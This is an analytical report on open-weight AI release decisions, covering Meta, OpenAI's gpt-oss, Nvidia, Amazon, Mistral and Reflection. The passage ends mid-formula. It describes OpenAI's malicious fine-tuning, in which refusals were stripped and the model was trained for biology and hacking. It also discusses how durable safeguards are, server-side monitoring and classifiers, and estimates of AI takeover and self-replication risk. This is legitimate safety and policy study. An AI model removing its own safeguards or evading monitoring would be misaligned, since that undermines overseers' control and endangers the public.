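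Meta ran some of its weapons-related tests on three open models that it doesn't name. The table gives Muse Spark's scores next to those of the strongest one, which helps in judging how much harm an open Muse Spark would have added.

| Ability tested | Muse Spark | Strongest open model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 |

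An open model already scored higher than Muse Spark on biology and matched it on the practical side of an attack. Muse Spark was clearly better only on chemistry. The high-risk finding is therefore a good reason to keep the weights private under Meta's own rules, but weaker evidence that publishing them would have made the world much more dangerous. The tests cover only part of what an attacker would need, and differences of a few points may not mean much.

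### The return in August

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published a long essay, and Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model under a permissive licence. Glimmer is small enough to run on a computer with a single graphics card. On its own, it would satisfy only the weakest definition of "release continues".

In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg presents wide access as a form of safety. He calls balance of power "the foundation of safety" and objects to the idea that AI is so dangerous that a few institutions must control it. This extends the 2024 argument about checks on bad actors to superintelligence. In 2025 he had treated superintelligence as a reason to be careful with open weights, but a year later he used it to argue for spreading the technology.

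The argument should apply most strongly to the most powerful models, since they would give their owners the most power, but Meta has opened its weaker ones. Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the essay, points out that Zuckerberg's plan could concentrate power in a platform like Meta, because personal superintelligence needs enormous data centres, which favour large companies. Meta would still control a personal agent that runs on its servers.

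Zuckerberg also wanted the US government to lower barriers to open models so that American companies could compete with Chinese ones, which were ahead, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). He defended distillation too, at a time when the Trump administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that used it on American models. He wanted to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe," as quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026).

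Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its newest large model, after Glimmer. On 2 September it launched version 1.3, which Wang considered competitive with Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of any current Chinese model. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Meta still planned to open 1.2 but hadn't decided whether to open 1.3. She also noted that the European Union's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover those the EU classes as a systemic risk, so opening 1.3 might not have spared Meta much regulation.

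### Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder

Meta kept the promise on 15 October by releasing Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) emphasizes that the model runs on two Mac Studio computers with a combined terabyte of memory. It fits because it takes up 816 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The machines must read 42 gigabytes for each token, which takes about 0.035 seconds at 1.2 terabytes a second, so they can generate at most about 29 tokens a second if they work in turn. That is fast enough for one person to use, and no company can monitor their use or cut off their access.

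Some people suspected that safety training had damaged the open-weight model, because it was weaker than Muse Spark 1.3. Lambert thought it was much more likely to be version 1.2 with extra safety training, which had lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by only one point. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it was version 1.2.

Three days earlier Meta had launched two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*). Muse Spark Open was well below Wonder Full. Lambert placed it above Mistral Large 4, which scored 38, and above GLM-5.2, but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the best Chinese open models at the time.

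The gap in practice may be larger than the scores suggest. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks Meta had trained them for and tasks it hadn't. Wonder Full did better on the trained tasks, and it did better on the untrained ones than those results would predict. Meta attributes this to a larger and stronger base model. If Meta is right, people who download the smaller Muse Spark 1.2 are probably missing some of the general ability that benchmarks measure badly.

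Muse Spark Open still counts as near-frontier. It arrived four months after GLM-5.2 and did slightly better. GLM-5.2 was about 3.4 months behind the frontier in June, so Muse Spark Open is at most about seven and a half months behind.

The licence is much more restrictive than Glimmer's. Besides the acceptable-use policy and the separate agreement for large companies, it requires products to display "Built with Muse". It allows research and other uses inside a company. The same terms cover the model's outputs and anything derived from the model, so Lambert thinks it is legally unclear whether people can safely train other models on those outputs. The conditions on outputs seem hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's position on distillation two months earlier, that everyone may learn from whatever they can observe.

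### What explains each turn

Meta published evidence for only one of its reasons for keeping Muse Spark closed, safety, and that evidence is decent. The model was high risk without safeguards, and some of the safeguards worked only on Meta's servers. But Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter shows that Meta was already moving away from open release, so the safety evidence can't be the whole explanation.

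The October release makes the safety explanation harder to assess. Muse Spark 1.2 was two versions newer than the model Wang had called unsuitable, and probably no worse at biology. Meta says that it gave the open version additional safety training and that the model met the thresholds for release under its framework, by then called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. But a user with the weights can remove safety training. The announcement reports no attempt to remove it and gives no sign that Meta trained the model to resist tampering. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

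Meta may have found a way to make the model much less dangerous, for example by keeping more of the relevant biology out of its training data. But it had already filtered the data for the first Muse Spark, and that model was still high risk. Alternatively, Meta may have decided that an open Muse Spark would make little difference once GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were available. I find the second explanation more plausible, but Meta hasn't given it.

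Llama 4's weak results explain why Zuckerberg replaced the team and started again, but not why Meta withheld the next model's weights, since a company with a mediocre model loses little by giving it away. At most, the results contributed indirectly, by leading Meta to spend so much on the next model that it wanted a return.

None of these documents gives the cost of training as a reason for closing a model, but Meta's business had changed. It trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt, and it sells access to the model. Muse Wonder Full is available only to subscribers of Muse Code, Meta's programming tool. The revenue limit in the Muse Spark Open licence also suggests that Meta wants income from its models, because other open developers use such clauses to get a share of what hosting companies earn. This commercial motive is a good explanation for keeping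 Wonder closed, but a weaker one for the first Muse Spark, which Meta barely sold.

Chinese competition probably helped bring Meta back. Zuckerberg named it as a concern in August, and the title of the October announcement calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open model. According to Lambert, without that week's releases from Meta and the American start-up Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. But competition doesn't explain why Meta stopped at version 1.2, which trailed the Chinese models. If Wang was right about version 1.3, Meta could have taken the lead by publishing it.

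Most of the evidence on Washington shows Meta trying to influence the government. Zuckerberg asked for looser rules, and Meta signed the industry's July letter in favour of open weights. Nothing in Meta's statements suggests that officials asked it to release a model. Even so, Muse Spark Open comes close to fulfilling the State of AI Report's forecast that a major lab would return to open release to win over the administration, since the model is near-frontier and Meta advertised it as an American achievement. Whether the forecast came true depends on how strictly one reads its condition about motive, because the announcement is mainly about people's freedom to run advanced models at home.

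### Whether Meta opens only what it has surpassed

Meta released two open models in 2026, each after a better closed one was available. Muse Glimmer was much weaker than the closed Muse Spark models. Muse Spark Open arrived 43 days after Muse Spark 1.3 and three days after the closed Muse Wonder. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wanted to keep Wonder proprietary and that Wang had mentioned security and performance.

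Two releases are weak evidence of a rule, and the order could have another explanation. When Meta promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 in August, it had not yet launched anything better. It then needed time for extra safety training and testing, and it launched two stronger generations in the 66 days before the weights came out. A company that releases models this quickly will often have a better one by the time it finishes preparing an open version, even if it has no policy of waiting.

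Muse Spark 1.3 is a better test of the rule, which would have allowed its release once Wonder replaced it as Meta's best model. Meta apparently hadn't published its weights by early December, since Raschka's comparison from that month has Amazon's Ergo as the best American open-weight model, level with closed models from June, while Wang had compared 1.3 with a closed model from September. Having a stronger closed model therefore doesn't seem to be enough for Meta to release a model's weights, though it may still be necessary.

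If Meta follows such a rule, its effect on the frontier lag depends on how quickly the company publishes each older model. Muse Wonder came 40 days after Muse Spark 1.3. At that pace, a model one generation old is only weeks behind Meta's best, and publishing it promptly could put Meta ahead of every other open developer. Waiting half a year each time would leave Meta behind the Chinese companies.

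## OpenAI's gpt-oss and testing a model for misuse before release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, the company tested how dangerous someone else could make them. It trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, then compared that version with its own danger thresholds and with open models already available. Meta's safety report on the first Muse Spark did not include this kind of test.

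### The August 2025 release

The larger model has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory because OpenAI stored most of the weights at 4.25 bits each. The smaller model has 20.9 billion parameters and needs 16 gigabytes. Both handle only text, reason step by step before they answer, and can use tools such as a web browser. Their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including in commercial products.

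OpenAI compared the gpt-oss models with its closed reasoning models. The larger gpt-oss model beat o3-mini and came close to o4-mini, which was less than four months old. It scored lower on factual knowledge, though. On a test of short factual questions without a browser, it got 17% right and o4-mini got 23%. On a general knowledge test in 14 languages, it averaged 81%, compared with 85% for o4-mini and 89% for o3, the strongest of the group. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, which the model card doesn't cover, so gpt-oss was further behind the company's best model than these scores suggest.

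OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the aim was to "get AI into the hands of the most people possible" (Fortune, 2025). heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reports that Altman had announced the models in March 2025 and postponed them indefinitely in July over security concerns. In heise online's view, OpenAI mainly wanted to stand up to Chinese competition.

Altman had once given a more calculating reason for such a release. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, he proposed publishing a model about as capable as GPT-3 before the start-up Stability did (quoted in Willison, 2026, from the evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit). He expected the release to discourage rivals from publishing similar models and to make it harder for new companies to raise money. An open model that competes with other open models but trails GPT-5 would serve that purpose well. But Altman wrote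 the email almost three years before gpt-oss came out, so it is weak evidence of why OpenAI released gpt-oss.

### How the test worked

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, but that is weak evidence of safety when anyone can retrain the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe OpenAI's alternative, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then retrained gpt-oss as that attacker would, using OpenAI's own training system.

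OpenAI first made a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused requests and was about as capable as the original. From then on, it assumed that refusal training would not stop a determined attacker. It then trained one version for biology, using a web browser and data from experts, and another for hacking. The hacking version trained on 264 challenges from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text.

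Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model is at the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, to create a known biological threat. Nobody can test that directly without helping novices make biological weapons, so the researchers used indirect measures, such as whether a model could find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. They also compared gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss was no better than o3, it should be below High too.

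This reasoning depends on the judgement about o3. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discussed such thresholds in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay he wrote shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. He estimated that there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3 was above them if someone drew out its full ability. He noted that o3 had outperformed expert virologists on a public troubleshooting test.

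The framework also covers AI self-improvement. OpenAI tested the ordinary gpt-oss models for it but made no specially trained version, because the models were far from the High threshold and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

### What the test found

In biology, the specially trained model was slightly worse than o3 overall and slightly better than the open models available at the time.

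| Test | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | Below their consensus score of 80% | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | Below 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Above 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | Below 36.4% | Worse | Clearly better |
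| Four tests by SecureBio, on average | Not reported | About the same | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |

SecureBio is a non-profit that works on biological risks. The fourth test is probably the most informative of OpenAI's own, because scientists wrote its 52 procedures from their own laboratory work and the answers weren't online. gpt-oss also beat its open rivals most clearly on this test, even before the special training. In the model card, which covers the final version of gpt-oss instead of the near-final one in the paper, o3 is ahead on unwritten knowledge as well.

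The comparison with open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues compared a specially trained, worst-case version of gpt-oss with ordinary versions of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, which an attacker could also have improved with special training.

Special training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. On professional-level contest problems, the trained model scored three percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original was within the margin of error. No model could get through any of five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches, rather than from hacking itself. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional problem to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for searching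 published code but would risk detection on a live system.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field. The company had also asked SecureBio, the evaluator METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method, though the decision to release the model remained OpenAI's. The reviewers received an early draft and unpublished details, questioned the researchers for an hour, and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. These changes included the test on unpublished procedures. OpenAI expected little benefit from using stronger supporting software in every test and did not adopt that recommendation.

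The researchers list other reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training data was small and patchy, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the programs they put around the model were basic. They also ran the test only once, in 2025. The weights remain available while data, software and training methods improve, so someone today may be able to make a more dangerous version than OpenAI did.

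### The rule and its ratchet

Wallace and colleagues present their results as one contribution to OpenAI's decision. Still, the questions they asked imply a rule. Let *W* be the ability of the most dangerous version an attacker could make, *H* the danger threshold, and *B* the ability of the best open model already available. OpenAI would then release a model if

*W* < *H* and *W* − *B* ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is an increase small enough to ignore. The first condition limits the absolute risk, and the second limits the marginal risk. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight here than in its earlier releases, because it would have no way to intervene after publishing the weights.

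On its own, the marginal condition can allow any level of danger. Each new model raises *B*, and the next developer measures its own model against the higher figure. After *n* releases, the best open model's score can rise by *nε*, even though every developer could truthfully say that its model added little. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on some test, the danger threshold is 70, and developers ignore increases of up to four points. Five releases that each add four points would reach the threshold. With several companies releasing models every few months, this might not take long.

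Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several points wide, so a real increase can be mistaken for no difference. Comparing each new model with the open models available on a fixed date would show the accumulated increase.

The baseline for judging gpt-oss changed while OpenAI was testing it. At first the company compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the specially trained gpt-oss was generally better. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI concluded that they were capable enough that gpt-oss would not add significantly to the biological abilities of open models. That may well be right, but the same model would have looked like a larger advance a month or two earlier.

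Wallace and colleagues saw this danger and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of small increases doesn't bring open models to the High or Critical level. The absolute condition prevents this, but only for developers who apply it. If another company publishes a model above *H*, a cautious developer could release an equally capable model and add almost no risk, yet the absolute condition would forbid it. If cautious developers drop that condition, the least cautious company sets the limit for all of them.

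### Whether the rule keeps open models behind

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects to holding back open models as a precaution. It argues that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because the models were weaker than its closed ones, including GPT-5, and that Meta was moving towards the same policy. If companies open only models that are safely behind the frontier, the essay argues, everyone who needs the best AI has to rent it from a few of them, without the privacy and control that open weights give. The essay proposes permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only on good evidence of a risk that no milder measure could reduce. It accepts outside testing before release and a documented decision, both of which gpt-oss had.

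The objection is partly right. Safeguards can make a model above the danger threshold acceptable as a closed product but not as an open-weight release, as under Meta's framework. If the threshold stays the same and closed models keep improving, the gap between what OpenAI sells and what it can publish will keep growing.

But OpenAI's rule limits a model's dangerous abilities and doesn't require it to trail closed models by any particular amount. Under that rule, a company could publish the best model in the world if its most dangerous version stayed below the High threshold. The limit could also rise if society became better protected, since the definition of High depends on how much a model actually helps an attacker. Wallace and colleagues call for more investment in such protection. OpenAI's caution hasn't held back open models in general. On 1 September 2026, by Mozilla's count, the best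 open model was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% as much.

The strength of the case also depends on the evidence of harm, which has changed since August 2025, when an AI Frontiers essay could plausibly argue that even the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage. That claim is no longer plausible for hacking, now that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits. The evidence for biology is still indirect, so the essay's call for better proof is more persuasive there.

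### Safeguards meant to survive release

A developer could avoid the dilemma by making a model that stays safe when other people retrain it. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might eventually reach the High level, and that releasing them safely would then probably require new methods of this kind.

Developers can try to train a finished model so that its safeguards are harder to undo with later training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) proposes one such method. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) finds that these defences are very hard to evaluate, and that tests can easily make them look more durable than they are.

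Another approach is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed text relevant to biological threats. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood.

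This is the most promising result of its kind, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or a search tool supplied it. In OpenAI's test, the biology version of gpt-oss's improvement came mostly from using the browser and no longer refusing. Filtering therefore protects least against an attacker whose model can look things up. The experiment also used models about a seventeenth the size of gpt-oss-120b, and a larger model may be better at working out what the filter removed.

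OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material, especially about biology, and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. The halving had little effect. On both biology and general tests, gpt-oss performed about as well as o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction. One consolation, according to Wallace and colleagues, is that attackers may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. The result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn a fact from half as many documents but not from none. The comparison also didn't measure the effect of the filter itself.

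Filtering is likely to be much harder for hacking than for biology. Gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it was bad at long tasks in general, and a developer can't remove the ability to plan, use tools and write code without ruining the product. For biology, Greenblatt guessed that filtering or similar methods might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. That would justify the effort, but it wouldn't make a dangerous model safe to publish. Meta's extra safety training for Muse Spark Open has even less evidence behind it.

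### Greenblatt's estimate of when withholding matters

OpenAI's absolute condition rests on the assumption that publishing a model above the High threshold would do more harm than good. Greenblatt questions this, even though he estimates that about 100,000 more people would die each year if open models could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons than if only well-guarded closed models could.

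Most of Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. Covid killed around 30 million people, and he thinks that such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. A 0.1% increase would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about a third of a percentage point, or a chance of much deadlier pandemics. He calls the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many reasonably competent people would try. At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, and he doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large.

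He nevertheless thinks the benefits probably outweigh the harm, because he is much more worried about AI systems taking over. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study and alter capable models, and let the public see what AI can do. He puts the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion people, to die from takeover and other causes. To offset 100,000 deaths, a year of open release would have to reduce that toll by only about one part in 16,000.

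By the same arithmetic, if open release increased the danger of takeover by even one part in 16,000, it would double the harm instead of offsetting it. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. A commenter objected that safety researchers had hardly used the full weights of DeepSeek's large models and mostly worked with much smaller ones, so withholding the largest models would not hinder safety research much. Greenblatt replied that he expected people to use somewhat larger models over time, but agreed that further open releases might not matter. His case would also be weaker if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

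He doesn't campaign for such releases, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also thinks people who worry mainly about takeover shouldn't campaign against them. In his view, they should press companies to test properly, report the results honestly and keep their promises, and should support measures such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

Greenblatt's view changes for more capable models. He thinks open release will probably be bad once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by perhaps 1.5 times, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He is less certain about models that can greatly accelerate research into new biological weapons, but thinks releasing them would probably be harmful too. He guesses that large companies and governments would be unlikely to want open release by then, though a company might still have a commercial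 reason to release a model or underestimate what it can do.

His order of concern is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's. He would tolerate the release of a model that reached the biology threshold, which OpenAI worked hardest to stay under. He considers speeding up AI research the most important ability, but OpenAI made no worst-case version for it. That omission was reasonable for gpt-oss, which was weak at such work, but would be hard to defend for a model of late 2026.

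### After gpt-oss

OpenAI appears not to have released another general-purpose open-weight model by early December 2026, although it signed the July 2026 industry letter in favour of open weights. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, in the same two sizes and under the same licence as gpt-oss. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes these models as versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify content under whatever safety policy a developer writes. OpenAI's newest listed releases, dated from late September to 4 November 2026, include GPT-6.1 Sol and an image generator, and it describes none of them as open-weight.

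OpenAI's closed models have passed the thresholds that gpt-oss stayed under. It treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, shortly before it released gpt-oss. It deployed its first model rated High for hacking in February 2026. In September it gave GPT-6 Astra the next rating up, "Critical".

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical level. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them without human help. The other is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a complete attack.

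OpenAI still judged Astra safe enough to sell, but many of the safeguards behind that decision depend on OpenAI controlling the model. Separate classifiers check for misuse, monitoring can stop unauthorised actions, accounts that seem risky face stricter limits, and only approved users get the most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company encrypts saved copies of the model during development. If people could download Astra, its refusal training would be the only safeguard that came with it. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around that training, but the gpt-oss experiment showed that refusal training gives little protection once someone can alter the model.

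Neither document mentions open weights, so any conclusion about them from the rating is an inference. A model like Astra would fail both parts of the gpt-oss rule. It is already far above the High threshold before anyone trains it to be more dangerous, and no open model is known to match its hacking ability, so publishing its weights would also add a great deal of risk.

The rule would probably prevent OpenAI from publishing even much weaker models. To stay below High in biology, an open model has to be less capable in that field than ChatGPT Agent was in July 2025, 17 months before December 2026. Unless OpenAI can remove a model's biological and hacking skills while keeping everything else, a new open model that passed OpenAI's test would be well behind the near-frontier models that other companies publish. That may be why gpt-oss has had no successor, though OpenAI hasn't said so. OpenAI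 also has commercial reasons to wait, because it earns its money from closed models.

Other developers don't have to follow OpenAI's rule. If open models stay 4–7 months behind in hacking, as AISI estimated, an open model should match the September version of Astra between January and April 2027. OpenAI could then release a comparable model without adding much risk, but its absolute condition would still forbid the release.

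## Why Nvidia, Amazon, Mistral and Reflection release weights

OpenAI sells access to closed models, so a good open model from OpenAI competes with its own products. Four other Western companies have less to lose, because each can earn money from a model it gives away. Nvidia sells the chips that most AI runs on, and Amazon rents out computing power. Mistral and the New York start-up Reflection AI sell services to organisations that want to control the AI they use. All four offered large open-weight models in 2026.

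### How far behind the models were

Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, is the strongest of the four companies' models. Amazon (2026) compared it with the other three and with the leading closed models. Amazon chose the tests and ran most of them itself, but all the models took the same tests. The first three columns of scores show the percentage of tasks each model solved on its first attempt.

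| Model | Amazon's private coding tasks | Amazon's private very long tasks | DeepSWE, a public coding test | GDPval-AA, professional work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | 65.4 | 20.5 | 74.2 | 86.2 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 39.4 | 7.5 | 59.1 | 86.7 |
| Reflection's Beam | 26.4 | 0.8 | 42.0 | 81.9 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.5, an older closed model | 55.3 | 7.3 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
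| Best closed model on each test | 85.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 90.8 |

Ergo was only a point behind the best closed model on DeepSWE, but it solved less than a third as many of the very long tasks. Raschka's estimate of 175 days is therefore probably too favorable to Ergo for long, unsupervised work.

Mistral Large 4 came out two weeks after Meta's Muse Spark Open and beat it on all twelve of Amazon's tests. Muse Spark Open was at most about seven and a half months behind the frontier, so Large 4 was probably no more than eight months behind. Reflection meant Beam to compete with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). If Beam matched GLM-5.2, it was also seven or eight months behind when it came out in October.

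Nemotron 3 Ultra could hardly do the coding tasks. Amazon's test setup may not have suited it, but it also scored only 3 points on an independent leaderboard's office automation test, where Beam scored 48.5. It is probably not near-frontier for this kind of work. Nvidia's later releases in 2026 were mostly smaller or more specialised. On 1 December Nvidia announced a new generation, Nemotron 4, but the first model is not due until early 2027.

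### Nvidia's free models and its chips

Two goods are complements if people use them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other, so a petrol company would gain if someone gave away cars. Nvidia could gain from free models in the same way, because it sells the chips they run on.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that free AI increases demand for chips, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026). Nvidia had just released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which runs on a single graphics processor. In its annual filing, Nvidia says it has sped up its open releases "in support of market development". In the quarter it reported in November 2026, $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue came from data centres, so even a 1% increase in those sales would add over $1 billion a quarter.

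But Nvidia also gains, at no cost, when Moonshot publishes a model that runs on Nvidia chips, so it needs a further reason to build its own. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* suggests that it wants to keep developers tied to its hardware. HKU SPACE's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* describes how Nvidia optimised that model for NVFP4, its own compact number format, which fits this explanation. Nvidia's own models also protect it if the best open models from other developers come to suit another company's chips.

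Nvidia's spending on open-weight models is unclear. The Decoder reported a plan to invest $26 billion in them over five years, which executives confirmed to WIRED. But according to *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, the $26 billion in Nvidia's filings is the value of its agreements to rent cloud computing, which also support other research and a cloud service that Nvidia sells, so open models may get only a fraction of it.

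Nvidia's August deal with the start-up Poolside is clearer evidence. Nvidia is paying $6 billion to license Poolside's technology and is hiring more than 100 of its engineers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Tao (2026) in *Nvidia’s $6b open-weight push highlights China’s AI pressure*. Nvidia aims to build an open model that can compete with DeepSeek and Kimi K3.

### Amazon's change of mind

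Amazon kept its earlier Nova models closed. In December 2025 it was selling customers access to partly trained versions of Nova, which they could finish training with their own data. At the time, Amazon warned that training open-weight models further without the original data risked damaging basic abilities such as following instructions. A year later it released Ergo, an open-weight model, and said it did so because customers wanted control. Customers had also asked for an open-weight model from an American provider, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*.

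Amazon can still charge for Ergo because few customers own machines that can run 1.1 trillion parameters. Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*). Amazon also keeps the fastest version for itself. Its "Turbo" mode produces 2,200 tokens a second on a new Amazon chip, compared with just over 400 for the standard service (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), said it was unclear how easily others could run a model that Amazon had optimised for its own chips.

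Like Nvidia, Amazon could earn money from other companies' open models. Bedrock already offered nearly 100 models, including ones from Moonshot, Mistral and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *Amazon Bedrock Adds 18 Open-Weight Models*. Ergo gives Amazon an American model to offer customers who won't use Chinese ones, and more computing work to run on its own chips. Some open-weight licences also require sharing revenue with the model's developer, which Amazon doesn't have to do with Ergo.

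### Mistral and Reflection sell independence

Mistral and Reflection, which have no chip business to protect, offer open weights as part of what they sell, because a supplier can't withdraw a copy that the customer holds.

Mistral released a preview of Large 4 in early October and the weights at the end of the month. It trained the model in Europe and advertises it as a foundation for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country or organisation controls itself. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is courting businesses that worry about losing access to closed models. That worry was reasonable after the US government asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models in mid-2026. The consultancy Booz Allen, one of the customers Mistral quotes, valued being able to adapt the model and keep data where clients require it.

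These customers are accepting a weaker model. Mistral published blind comparisons of code in which graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78% of prompts. The graders preferred Large 4 to the Chinese open models tested, and Mistral called it the best open-weight model for coding. Moonshot overtook it a few days later with Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the tests Mistral had cited, Amazon measured 63% for Kimi and 30% for Large 4. Mistral had reported 41% for Large 4, so Amazon may have used a less favourable setup or an older version.

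Reflection targets Western companies and governments that can't or won't use Chinese models, as Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*. Before it released Beam, the company had agreements with several US government agencies, according to Forlini (2026) in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*. Its chief executive argues that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open". Beam has 501 billion parameters and trails the top Chinese models, so Reflection sells it on cost. The company trained Beam to finish tasks in fewer tokens, which lowers the cost per task even if the price per token is no lower, as Marshall (2026) explains in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*.

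A trailing model can still find users. Lambert observes that Western open-weight models get far more adoption than Chinese models of the same size and performance. A company with no earlier models can also use a public release to show investors and potential hires what its team can do. The Poolside deal suggests that such a team can be worth billions, though that is only one case.

The income is less certain. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) lists adapting models for customers, hosting them, and selling agents built on them as possible sources. It cites Linux and Android as precedents for profitable businesses built on open systems, but acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. One difference is that many companies share the work of improving Linux, whereas Mistral pays for each new training run itself.

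### When publishing pays

A company that cares only about profit should publish a finished model if

*C* + *A* > *R* + *L*,

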